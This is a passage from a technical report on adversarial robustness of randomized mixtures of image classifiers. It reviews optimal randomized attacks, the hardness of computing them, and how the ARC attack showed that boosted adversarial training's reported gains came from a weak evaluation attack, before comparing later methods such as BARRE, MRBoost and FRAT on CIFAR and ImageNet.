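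Both methods depend on an attack oracle. If the attack misses perturbations that would fool a particular network, $g_i$ is too small for that network, and the algorithm gives it too much weight. An earlier paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), sets consistency as a minimum standard for attacks on mixtures. An attack is consistent if, whenever all members classify an input correctly and some perturbation would fool at least one of them, the attack finds such a perturbation. Testing a mixture with an inconsistent attack overestimates its robustness, though even a consistent attack may not find the best perturbation.

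The choice of attack matters when the gains are this small. The mixture of four ResNet-18 networks had a measured risk of 48.6% under the strongest attack tested, but only 45.5% under a version of PGD that uses the members' average loss. Using the lower figure would have doubled the apparent gain from mixing.

### The optimal randomised attack

The attacker can also randomise. If a randomised attack makes every given classifier err at least 40% of the time, no mixture of them has a risk below 40%. By the minimax theorem, the highest error rate that a randomised attack can guarantee against each of them equals the risk of the best mixture.

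Perdomo and Singer compute such attacks one image at a time. In each round, they find the best perturbation against the current mixture of classifiers and use Hedge to shift weight away from those it fools. The final attack draws one of the perturbations at random. If the perturbation found in each round is exactly the best one, $4(\ln M)/\delta^2$ rounds are enough to get within $\delta$ of the optimum for $M$ classifiers. For five classifiers and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 2,600 rounds. In their experiments, they ran only 30 and found the attack converged much faster than this bound guarantees.

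They tested the attacks on the five ImageNet networks and on five linear classifiers for the digits 0, 1 and 2, each trained on a different random quarter of the pixels. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for each image, averaged over 100 images:

| Attack | Linear classifiers | ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Made for one classifier | 100% | 99% |
| Made for the averaged classifier | 55% | 55% |
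| One perturbation against the even mixture | 30% | 36% |
| Randomised, PGD best responses | 52% | 24.2% |
| Randomised, exact best responses | 16.8% | not computable |

Attacking the averaged classifier works poorly because members the attack has already fooled still influence the gradient, and because fooling the average may require fooling only a few members.

The linear classifiers also allow a rare direct measurement of how far an attack oracle falls short of the optimum. With PGD, the best classifier kept an accuracy of 52%, whereas the exact optimum was 16.8%. PGD minimised a weighted sum of losses, each of which reaches zero when its classifier fails. Perdomo and Singer prove that for linear classifiers this method comes arbitrarily close to the minimum of that sum, which is zero if some perturbation fools all of them. The budget in this experiment often ensured that no perturbation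 did, and the minimum may then be at a perturbation that fools few of them. The exact optimum for the ImageNet networks is unknown and may be well below 24.2%.

These accuracies also overstate what a real mixture would achieve. Perdomo and Singer solve a separate game for each image, so the probability of choosing each classifier can change from image to image. Suppose there are two images and two classifiers, with the first classifier safe only on the first image and the second safe only on the second. Choosing separately for each image gives an accuracy of 100%, but any mixture with fixed probabilities gets 50%.

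### How hard the attacker's problem is

For $M$ linear classifiers and $K$ classes, the classifiers' combined predictions divide the input space into at most $K^M$ convex regions. An exact oracle solves one convex problem per region to find the point nearest the input, then picks the reachable region with the highest error. With five classifiers, it solves up to 243 problems for three classes and up to 100,000 for ten. This is manageable for a few classifiers, but the number of problems grows exponentially as classifiers are added.

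Perdomo and Singer also give a proof of NP-hardness, which means that no fast algorithm for all cases is likely to exist. However, their proof concerns finding a perturbation with an error of exactly some value $B$. In their construction, one perturbation fools every classifier and is easy to find, so the proof doesn't show that the best response itself is hard to compute. Meunier and colleagues give a more suitable argument. Place the input at the origin and let each linear classifier fail when its score turns negative. Finding the perturbation that fools the most classifiers is then the same as finding a linear classifier with the fewest errors on a set of points, which is known to be NP-hard. (A score of exactly zero has to count as correct here, since otherwise the attacker would win without moving.)

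Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* that it is NP-hard, even for a single input, to decide whether a randomised attack can force a given error rate on every neural network in a set. Their proof uses an error rate of 1, where randomising is unnecessary because every perturbation in the mixture would have to fool every network by itself.

They also bound the number of attacks that an optimal mixture needs. In a data set of $N$ images, all that matters about an attack is how many errors it causes on each of the $M$ networks. Each count is between 0 and $N$, and attacks with the same counts are interchangeable, so $(N+1)^M$ attacks suffice, or 125 for four images and three networks. The attacker's linear program gives a much smaller bound. It has one constraint per network, plus the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, so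 some optimal solution uses at most $M$ attacks, or three in this example.

Gross and colleagues encode the search as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the solver proves that no solution exists, no attack with the chosen number of perturbation rules can reach the target error rate. Most of their tests used three networks, four images of at most 10 by 10 pixels and two classes. Many finished within a minute or two, but some reached the two-hour limit.

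The number of attacks allowed in the search affects what a negative result proves. In one test with three networks and four images, Gross and colleagues classed the set as robust at a target error rate of 0.9 after allowing only two attacks. If every attack fails on at least one pair of network and image, two attacks can force an error rate of at most 0.875 on all three networks, but three can reach 0.917. The search therefore didn't rule out that three attacks could meet the target. Their negative results at a target of 1 don't have this problem, because if several attacks together can meet that target, one of them alone can too.

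Eleven other tests compared the solver's attack with an even mixture of three attacks, each optimised against a different network. The even mixture forced an error rate of only 1/3 every time, because at least one network failed only under the attack made for it. The solver found a single perturbation of each image that fooled all three networks.

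## Experiments with two-classifier mixtures, and the attack that retested them

The theorems on mixtures assume a given list of classifiers, which in practice must be trained. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues reported that a mixture of two networks classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Two years later, two research groups trained such mixtures again, attacked them differently and found no advantage over a single network.

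### One best response to one attack

Pinot and colleagues call their method boosted adversarial training. It has four steps:

1. Train a network $h_1$ adversarially, using 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.
2. Attack every training image against $h_1$ and store the altered images.
3. Train a second network $h_2$ on the stored images in the ordinary way, with no further attacks.
4. For each new input, draw $h_2$ with a fixed probability $\alpha$ and $h_1$ otherwise.

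They chose $\alpha$ by trying a grid of values, and their main results use 0.2.

In double-oracle terms, this is a single call to the classifier's oracle. $h_2$ is an approximate best response to one pure attack, the one made for $h_1$. The procedure never solves a restricted game or computes the attacker's best response to the new pair. Computing that response would have exposed a serious weakness, because $h_2$ was not trained against attacks aimed at itself. When Dbouk and Shanbhag later trained such pairs on four datasets, PGD reduced the accuracy of $h_2$ to between 0% and 0.13%.

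Pinot and colleagues also describe a version with more than two networks, but they tested only pairs. In the larger version, each new network trains on attacks against the current mixture, and the weights of all earlier networks are multiplied by $1-\alpha$. Trying another value of $\alpha$ would therefore mean retraining every network from the third onwards.

The experiments relied on the paper's theorem that a suitable mixture beats any single classifier. For a mixture that draws $h_1$ 80% of the time, the theorem requires a penalty between 0.2 and 0.8 for each image the attacker moves. PGD moves every image without any penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment.

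### The reported gain

The networks were WideResNet-28-10s, which have 28 layers and many channels per layer. Besides CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a similar collection of images in 100 classes. They ran PGD for 100 steps of 2/255, five times as many steps as in training, and kept the best result from three random starts. They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that causes an error, and counted it as a failure if that perturbation exceeded the budget. To attack a mixture, they averaged the two networks' outputs or losses, weighted by the probability of drawing each network, and followed the gradient of the average.

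| | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner, 0.4 | Carlini–Wagner, 0.6 | Carlini–Wagner, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single network | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, mixture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100, single network | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100, mixture | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Part of the 13-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from the choice of $h_1$. According to the paper's supplement, the mixture that reached 0.55 started from a network whose robust accuracy was already 0.46. Starting from the network with 0.42, the mixture reached 0.52. So the second network appeared to add 9 or 10 points.

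The evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. Researchers already expected new defences to be tested against adaptive attacks, and Pinot and colleagues followed a published list of checks. Doubling the number of PGD steps to 200 made no difference, and the loss had settled by the end of the attack. Adding a constant to the networks' scores also had no effect, and raising the attacker's budget drove the accuracy to zero.

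These checks mostly test whether the attack maximises its own objective. They provide little evidence about whether that objective agrees with the mixture's error rate, and in this case it didn't. Pinot and colleagues did warn that their method offered no certified guarantee and that, given the field's history, better attacks would probably appear.

### How an attack on the average can miss

Two straight boundaries in a plane, with illustrative numbers, show the problem. An input sits at (0, 0), and the attacker can move it by a distance of 1 in any direction. Classifier 1 is right as long as the first coordinate is below 0.9, and classifier 2 is right as long as the second is. Their scores for the correct label are $0.9-x_1$ and $0.9-x_2$, and the mixture picks each classifier with probability 1/2.

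Moving the input to (1, 0) fools classifier 1, and moving it to (0, 1) fools classifier 2. Either move gives the mixture an error of 1/2, which is the best the attacker can do, because fooling both classifiers would take a move of at least $0.9\sqrt2\approx1.27$.

An attack on the average loss moves equally towards both boundaries and stops between them, at about (0.71, 0.71). It crosses neither boundary, so the mixture's error is zero. Yet the average cross-entropy is higher there than at (1, 0), 0.60 compared with 0.54. The point maximises the average loss, and further steps or restarts lead back to it.

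Averaging the scores before computing the loss leads to the same point, because the average score, $0.9-(x_1+x_2)/2$, is lowest there. The two versions differ when the classifiers are more confident. If the scores changed ten times as fast, the average loss would be highest very close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and most random starts would lead to one of them, while averaging the scores would still lead to the diagonal.

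Dbouk and Shanbhag describe what happens with any number of linear classifiers. Let classifier $i$ have weights $w_i$ and drawing probability $\alpha_i$, and let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. The gradient of the average cross-entropy is

$$g=-y\sum_i \alpha_i\,\lambda_i\,w_i ,$$

where each $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how confident classifier $i$ is. A single linear classifier with weights $\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$ would give PGD the same direction. So at each step the attack is aimed at an auxiliary classifier that may not belong to the mixture at all. In the plane, the auxiliary classifier has a diagonal boundary.

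They then prove that this attack is inconsistent, so it can fail to find a successful perturbation when one exists. Their proof uses two linear classifiers with opposite weights. A one-dimensional example has scores $1+x$ and $1-x$, an input at 0 and a budget of 2. Moving the input by 2 in either direction fools one classifier, but the two gradients cancel at 0, so the attack never moves the input.

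The proof depends on this unlucky starting point, because the attack moves outwards and succeeds from any other. The theorem therefore shows that the attack isn't guaranteed to succeed, but not that it often fails. The two boundaries in the plane better illustrate how a well-run attack can fail.

Boosted adversarial training makes such conflicts likely. $h_2$ is trained to classify correctly the images that fool $h_1$, so a perturbation that fools $h_1$ tends not to fool $h_2$. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute the false sense of robustness to this. An attacker has to choose which network to fool, but an average loss encourages a compromise.

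Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, found the same fault independently and described it as a mismatch. The attack averaged the networks' raw scores, whereas the mixture draws one network and uses its answer. Raw scores can have very different scales, as Pinot and colleagues had noticed, so a network with large scores can dominate the average even if the mixture rarely draws it. Zhang and colleagues changed the attack to minimise

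$$w\,p_1(x+\delta)+(1-w)\,p_2(x+\delta),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that network $i$ assigns to the correct label and $w$ is the probability of drawing $h_1$. When the networks are confident, this is close to the mixture's chance of being right.

### The retest

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own remedy, an attack called ARC (short for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers"), takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the mixture draws most often. It estimates the shortest way across that classifier's boundary, adds a step in that direction to the current perturbation and rescales the result to fit the budget. It keeps the new perturbation only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise, then moves to the next classifier. In the plane, the first step already reaches (1, 0).

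ARC is provably consistent for linear classifiers with two classes. For neural networks, ARC uses a linear approximation around the current point and repeats the process over many small steps, but this guarantee no longer holds.

They trained new mixtures using Pinot and colleagues' recipe, on five architectures and four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

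| Dataset and network | Single network, PGD | Mixture, average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.23 | 59.27 | 44.59 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
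| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

The middle column reproduces the original finding, with the mixture well ahead of the single network every time. ARC lowers the mixture's accuracy by 14.0 to 20.4 percentage points. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255, the drop is between 4.3 and 14.5 points. In all sixteen settings, the mixture is ahead of the single network under the old attack and behind it under ARC. In double-oracle terms, the attacker's oracle had a shortfall of at least 20.39 points on the ResNet-20 mixture.

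Simple arithmetic would have revealed the problem without a new attack. The ResNet-20 mixture drew $h_1$ about 90% of the time. PGD against $h_1$ alone reduces the accuracy of $h_1$ to 45.66%, so the mixture's accuracy on the same perturbed images is at most $0.9\times45.66+10\approx51.1\%$, even if $h_2$ never makes a mistake. The mixture's accuracy was 61.10% under the attack designed for it, so that attack was weaker than one that ignores $h_2$.

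The attacker can also make one perturbation for each network and, on each image, use the one that lowers the mixture's accuracy more. PGD fools $h_2$ on every image, so the mixture's accuracy is at most $0.9\times45.66+0.1\times54.34\approx46.5\%$. These two ordinary attacks account for about 70% of the difference between 61.10% and 40.71%.

Adding random starts to the old attack made it less effective. The ResNet-20 mixture's measured accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.80% with a random start, and to 62.95% with ten random restarts. The restarts find perturbations with a higher average loss, but in this case those perturbations fool the mixture slightly less often.

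The 
method for choosing the drawing probability added to the problem. Dbouk and Shanbhag followed the original procedure and picked the probability that gave the highest accuracy under the average-loss attack, which can favour mixtures on which the attack performs poorly. When they varied the probability and measured with ARC instead, using $h_1$ alone was always best, in line with their later theorem on mixing classifiers of unequal risk.

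The table's figures for the single network and the mixture are not directly comparable, because the単 single network was tested with PGD and the mixture with ARC. ARC also works on single networks, where it is a little stronger than PGD. It lowers the accuracy of the single ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 to 42.36%, which shrinks the mixture's deficit from 5.0 to 1.7 points. Dbouk and Shanbhag report results with ARC used on both models for eight combinations of dataset and norm. The mixture was behind by 0.9 to 5.7 points in seven of them. The exception was SVHN with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, where the mixture was ahead by 52.01% to 49.01%.

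Zhang and colleagues reached the same verdict with a different attack and a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Test | Accuracy of the mixture |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.08% |
| Perturbations made for $h_1$ only | 54.60% |
| Attack of Pinot and colleagues on the mixture | 60.72% |
| Attack on the averaged probabilities | 37.37% |

A single adversarially trained network of the same design had 80.29% clean accuracy and 45.08% accuracy under PGD. Here, too, the attack designed for the mixture was weaker than reusing the perturbations for $h_1$. Neither group attacked the original WideResNet-28-10 networks, but the apparent gain reappeared whenever they followed the recipe and used the old attack, and disappeared under both new attacks. The explanation therefore very likely applies to the original result.

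### Other ways of making networks differ

The weakness extends beyond boosted adversarial training. Any method that makes the members' gradients point in different directions can make an average-loss attack look weak. DVERGE, for example, trains several networks together so that each resists perturbations made for the others. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three published DVERGE networks for CIFAR-10 and picked one uniformly at random. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly under perturbations made for another member, but failed completely under perturbations made for itself.

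At 8/255, this mixture was 43.36% accurate under the average-loss attack, close to a single adversarially trained network. ARC reduced its accuracy to 14.88%. On average, the average-loss attack fooled about 1.7 of the three networks per image, and ARC fooled about 2.6. The 87% figure did not reflect this vulnerability because it was measured with perturbations made for one network at a time.

Estimates of a mixture's robustness could be off by much less when each network was robust on its own. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained eight ResNet-20s from different random starts, and each had about 62% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack. The two attacks gave fairly similar results for an even mixture of the eight. The gain from mixing was real under both attacks, but it was less than three percentage points.

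### What a stronger attack can prove

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the networks on the altered images, confirming that each change is within the budget and counting the errors. ARC's result for the ResNet-20 mixture therefore proves that its accuracy on those test images is at most 40.71% when the attacker plays optimally, and that the figure of 61.10% was far too high. A failed attack does not prove that a mixture is robust, since a better perturbation may exist. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, most of which had already faced adaptive attacks.

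The SVHN exception shows that ARC also misses perturbations. ARC fooled $h_1$ on 50.99% of the images and $h_2$ on all of them. Suppose again that the mixture draws $h_1$ 90% of the time. An attacker who fools $h_1$ wherever possible and $h_2$ elsewhere leaves an accuracy of at most $0.1\times50.99+0.9\times49.01\approx49.2\%$. No choice of drawing probabilities could raise this limit above 50%, so the reported 52.01% is too high. At a weight of 0.9, the mixture's lead over the single network's measured 49.01% is at most 0.2 points, rather than the apparent three.

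Even a consistent attack can miss the most damaging perturbation. If the two boundaries in the plane move from 0.9 to 0.6, the average-loss attack still goes to (0.71, 0.71), which now fools both classifiers. The version of ARC in the consistency proof first goes to (1, 0), which fools classifier 1. Its next candidate is about (0.54, 0.84), which fools classifier 2 but makes classifier 1 right again. ARC stops with an error of 1/2, although an error of 1 was possible. The version for neural networks takes smaller steps and may avoid this particular failure, but it's safer to run both attacks and keep the more damaging perturbation for each image.

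In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag improved ARC by making it visit the classifiers in random order, so that it wouldn't favour the same members of an evenly weighted mixture each time. The new version lowered the measured accuracy of nine newer mixtures by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points more than the original ARC did. The attack on averaged probabilities, which had been enough to break boosted adversarial training, left these mixtures with accuracies 1.9 to 3.6 points higher than the new version of ARC did.

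A proof can bound robustness from the other side. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, worked on such guarantees before the retests appeared. Their classifier adds random Gaussian noise to each input, which amounts to drawing from infinitely many slightly different classifiers. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, moving the input by an $\ell_2$ distance $r$ changes the probability of a correct answer by at most

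$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $r=\sigma=0.5$ this is about 0.38, so a classifier with an accuracy of 82% on noisy images keeps at least 44% under any attack of that size. On CIFAR-10 they report a clean accuracy above 0.82 and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Boosted adversarial training had seemed to offer 0.60 at a budget of 0.4 and 0.57 at 0.6, but those figures depended on the attack, and a stronger attack can't invalidate the 0.45.

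## Experiments with mixtures trained against stronger attacks

Boosted adversarial training failed because its second network had no robustness of its own, which a weak attack did not reveal. Several other methods attack the whole mixture during training, so each network has to withstand perturbations aimed at itself as well as at the others. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers reported that such methods improved robust accuracy by roughly one to five percentage points over a single network of the same architecture. Much higher accuracies have since been reported. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the best mixture described below has a robust accuracy of 52.13%, while the most robust model mentioned earlier from the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 75.28%, though under a different attack.

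### Choosing probabilities for a fixed list

Meunier and colleagues began with the simpler problem of finding the best drawing probabilities for $L$ given classifiers. Their oracle algorithm is a subgradient method like the one Dbouk and Shanbhag later used, but its step size stays constant. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$ and the step size is $2/(M\sqrt{LT})$ in all $T$ rounds, the best mixture found exceeds the lowest possible risk on the training data by at most

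$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}.$$

Here $\delta$ bounds the attack's error. For every classifier, the loss under the approximate attack must be within $\delta$ of the loss under a true best response.

With four classifiers, exact attacks and the error rate as the loss, 160,000 rounds guarantee a risk within one percentage point of the optimum. The corresponding guarantee for Dbouk and Shanbhag's shrinking steps needed about $10^{96}$ rounds. But running the algorithm for longer doesn't reduce the term $2\delta$, which comes from the attack's error. If the attack is off by five points on each classifier, the algorithm can't guarantee a risk closer than ten points to the optimum, and nobody knows $\delta$ for PGD on deep networks.

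Their other algorithm needs no attack oracle. It draws $m$ random points $u_1,\dots,u_m$ from the allowed set around each input and replaces the attacker's maximum with a smooth average that favours high losses:

$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \exp\big(\bar\ell(u_j)/\alpha\big)\Big),$$

where $\bar\ell(u_j)$ is the mixture's expected loss at $u_j$. If two sampled points have losses 0 and 1, this gives 0.62 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.93 for $\alpha=0.1$, and it approaches 1 as $\alpha$ goes to zero. Because the objective is now smooth, an accelerated gradient method can reduce the optimisation error in proportion to $1/T^2$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$.

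The average is close to the true maximum only if $\alpha$ is small, but a smaller $\alpha$ increases the number of samples needed to guarantee a small sampling error. The bound on this error is of order $Me^{M/\alpha}\sqrt{(\log L)/m}$. With ten classifiers, $M=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, getting the bound below 0.01 takes about $10^{13}$ samples per input, ignoring constants. On images, where a random point is very unlikely to be a good attack, Meunier and colleagues replaced the random points with the results of five short PGD runs. They also set $\alpha=0.001$, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

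Both algorithms were tested on points in a plane. One class was a Gaussian centred at the origin, and the other was a mixture of two Gaussians centred three units to the left and right. The classifiers were ten random straight lines, each misclassifying fewer than 40% of the 1,000 unperturbed training points. The attacker tried 1,000 random moves per point and kept the most damaging, which in two dimensions is probably close to an exact best response. Both algorithms converged, and the smoothed one approached the oracle algorithm's solution as $\alpha$ decreased. For attack budgets above 2, the best mixture had a lower risk than the best single classifier.

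This setting favours mixing because no straight line can separate the middle cloud from both of its neighbours, much as neither $f_1$ nor $f_2$ could in the earlier one-dimensional game. A richer family of classifiers might contain a single classifier that does as well as the mixture.

### Training up to four networks together

For CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained the networks and their drawing probabilities in alternation:

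1. Take a batch of images and attack it with ten steps of PGD against the current mixture.
2. Pick one of the networks at random and take a gradient step on its weights using the altered images.
3. After about 50 such steps per network, keep the networks fixed and update the drawing probabilities 25 times.

The guarantees for fixed classifiers don't apply to this procedure, which Meunier and colleagues call a heuristic. With a single network, the procedure is ordinary adversarial training.

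They trained one to four ResNet-18 networks, each for 200 passes through the data. For the final test they used AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 100 steps and five restarts. They ran it with cross-entropy and with the DLR loss, which depends on the differences between the network's scores but not on their overall scale. The mixtures beat the single network by a little over one percentage point without losing clean accuracy. Training two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, training three took about eight times as long, and training four took about twelve times as long, because each network needs its own passes through the data and every attack has to compute gradients for all the networks.

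A gain of one point is small compared with the uncertainty in the experiment. Meunier and colleagues trained each set-up only twice and reported the better run. In each run they kept the version of the mixture that was most robust to 20 steps of PGD on the test images. With five networks, they therefore kept the version from near the end of training, after 198 passes, although its robust accuracy under AutoPGD was 45.3%, compared with 47.6% after 101 passes.

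The attacks also followed the gradient of the networks' average loss, both in training and in the final test. This kind of attack had made boosted adversarial training look more robust than it was, but that only became clear the following year.

### Adding one network at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed their method, BARRE, after breaking boosted adversarial training. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training. Each new network starts from a copy of the previous one's weights and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, while the earlier networks stay fixed. Because the attacks also target the new network, it has to remain robust itself. Every ten passes through the data, the method recomputes the probability of drawing each network.

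Like a double-oracle method, BARRE adds classifiers to a growing list and reweights the whole list. But it computes new perturbations for every batch and then discards them instead of keeping a list of attacks.

Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with two other ways of obtaining a list of networks: adversarially training each network independently from different random starting weights, and MRBoost, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*. MRBoost is meant for a deterministic ensemble that averages its members' outputs, but Dbouk and Shanbhag drew one member at random instead. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at 8/255 under the version of their attack ARC that visits the networks in random order.

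| Dataset and network | Single network | Independent training | MRBoost, random draw | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five ResNet-20s | 41.99 | 45.77 | 46.66 | 47.35 |
| CIFAR-10, five MobileNetV1s | 46.22 | 49.57 | 48.91 | 49.91 |
| CIFAR-10, four ResNet-18s | 48.72 | 51.43 | 51.82 | 52.13 |
| CIFAR-100, five ResNet-20s | 17.69 | 19.65 | 21.04 | 21.11 |
| CIFAR-100, five MobileNetV1s | 23.45 | 25.74 | 25.95 | 27.53 |
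| CIFAR-100, four ResNet-18s | 24.15 | 26.73 | 25.65 | 26.93 |

BARRE has the highest robust accuracy in every row, with gains of 2.8 to 5.4 points over a single network. Training the networks independently gives 56% to 93% of that gain, so most of it doesn't come from training them against each other. For the four ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, independent training gives 2.71 of the 3.41 points.

Training networks with BARRE also takes more computation than training them independently. Attacking a mixture of $m$ networks takes about $m$ times as many gradient computations as attacking one. By that count, training four networks with BARRE takes nearly ten times the computation of ordinary adversarial training, compared with four times for four independent networks. The BARRE figure excludes the updates to the drawing probabilities.

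The individual networks' results explain why the extra gain is small. As shown earlier, a mixture's accuracy is its members' average accuracy plus the average matching penny gap, which measures how often the attacker has to choose which member to fool. The CIFAR-10 figures below are this report's own calculations from the published accuracies of the members and mixtures.

| Networks | Training | Members' average accuracy | Gap | Mixture's accuracy |
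|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-20s | independent | 42.08 | 3.69 | 45.77 |
| | BARRE | 39.82 | 7.53 | 47.35 |
| Five MobileNetV1s | independent | 46.38 | 3.19 | 49.57 |
| | BARRE | 42.28 | 7.63 | 49.91 |
| Four ResNet-18s | independent | 48.62 | 2.81 | 51.43 |
| | BARRE | 46.04 | 6.09 | 52.13 |

BARRE roughly doubles the gap, so it makes the networks fail in more different ways. But each new network is less robust than the one before, which cancels most of the benefit. With MobileNetV1, the gap grows by 4.4 points and the average accuracy falls by 4.1.

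MRBoost's members lose robustness even faster. Its fifth MobileNetV1 classified only 33.40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. The mixture performed best when it never drew this network, which raised its accuracy from 48.05% to 48.91%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained a second ResNet-20 against ARC and compared this with training against a weaker attack, PGD on the networks' averaged probabilities. Training with ARC gave higher clean accuracy and much higher robust accuracy on the training images, but lower robust accuracy on the test images. They suspect that ARC's perturbations of the training images generalise poorly, so they train BARRE with the weaker attack and use ARC only for testing.

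### Drawing one network or running them all

Dbouk and Shanbhag's main argument for BARRE is the cost of using it, since a random draw runs only one network per image. They compared BARRE with MRBoost used as intended, with averaged outputs and four networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | MRBoost | 76.96 | 46.34 | 324 million |
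| | BARRE | 75.95 | 46.44 | 81 million |
| MobileNetV1 | MRBoost | 80.14 | 49.36 | 1.2 billion |
| | BARRE | 79.54 | 49.38 | 312 million |
| ResNet-18 | MRBoost | 85.07 | 52.15 | 4.4 billion |
| | BARRE | 83.54 | 52.13 | 1.1 billion |

Robust accuracy is practically the same, and BARRE needs a quarter of the computation per image. The saving is smaller for ResNet-18, because MRBoost already reached 52.15% with three networks. The deterministic ensembles' clean accuracy is also 0.6 to 1.5 points higher. Both kinds of ensemble need the same memory, since all the networks have to be available.

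Mixing small networks can also require less computation at test time than one larger network. A mixture of five ResNet-20s reaches 47.35% with 81 million operations per image, while a single adversarially trained MobileNetV1 reaches 46.22% with 312 million. A mixture of five MobileNetV1s beats a single ResNet-18 by 1.2 points with less than a third of the computation. For someone with plenty of memory but little computing power, the reduced computation is a better reason to randomise than robustness alone.

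### Sampling strategies instead of searching for the best one

In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let both the classifier and the attacker randomise during training. Their method, FRAT, keeps a small number of networks, each with a probability of being drawn. In every step, it moves each network's weights along that network's gradient and updates the probabilities by the Hedge rule, which multiplies each one by a factor that is larger when the network's loss is lower.

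The attacker samples perturbations at random instead of looking for the worst one. Within the budget, the probability density of a perturbation is proportional to $e^{\bar\ell/\beta}$, where $\bar\ell$ is the mixture's expected loss under that perturbation, so a small $\beta$ concentrates the attack on the most damaging perturbations. FRAT draws approximate samples by adding Gaussian noise to each step of PGD, and this takes about as long as ordinary PGD.

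Xie and colleagues prove that an idealised version of FRAT converges to a mixed equilibrium, with exploitability shrinking roughly as $1/T$ with running time $T$. This version runs in continuous time and starts from infinitely many networks spread over the whole space of possible weights. The theorem also requires the weights to follow their gradients at a rate of order $1/T^2$. Since the gradients are bounded, each network moves a distance of at most order $1/T$ in the whole run. In effect, the theorem covers a search through a vast population of random networks in which the good ones gain probability. The bound also contains a term proportional to the number of weights divided by $T$, and that number is about 11 million for a ResNet-18.

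The experiments used two to four networks and relied mostly on gradient steps, so the theorem barely applies to them. In the theory, the attacker responds to the average of all past mixtures, as in fictitious play, but in the image experiments it responded only to the current mixture.

Xie and colleagues also retrained the earlier methods with ResNet-18 networks. The table gives accuracy in percent at the end of training. "Both" is accuracy against the combination of AutoPGD with cross-entropy and AutoPGD with DLR.

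| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | Cross-entropy | DLR | Both | CIFAR-100, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| Boosted adversarial training | 80.6 | 53.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 22.5 |
| Meunier and colleagues, 2 networks | 79.6 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 23.7 |
| Meunier and colleagues, 4 networks | 79.2 | 50.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 24.2 |
| FRAT, 2 networks | 81.1 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 23.9 |
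| FRAT, 4 networks | 81.6 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 49.4 | 25.5 |

With four networks, FRAT beat the single network by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. Each training step on CIFAR-10 took 3.19 seconds, compared with 0.72 for the single network. The method of Meunier and colleagues did slightly worse than a single network on CIFAR-10, so their original one-point gain was not reproduced, and adding networks made no difference.

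*MAT* (Zhong, Chen and Wang, 2023) takes a similar approach to fine-tuning language models, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. The attacker perturbs the vectors that represent the words, not the words themselves. The training loss is the ordinary loss on clean text plus a penalty for any change the perturbation causes in the model's output.

Zhong and colleagues start from a game between a distribution over model weights and a distribution over perturbations. They solve it in theory with entropic mirror descent, a continuous form of Hedge. A distribution over hundreds of millions of weights is too large to store, so the practical method takes noisy gradient steps and treats the results as samples from the two distributions. It then replaces each set of samples with a moving average and returns one model.

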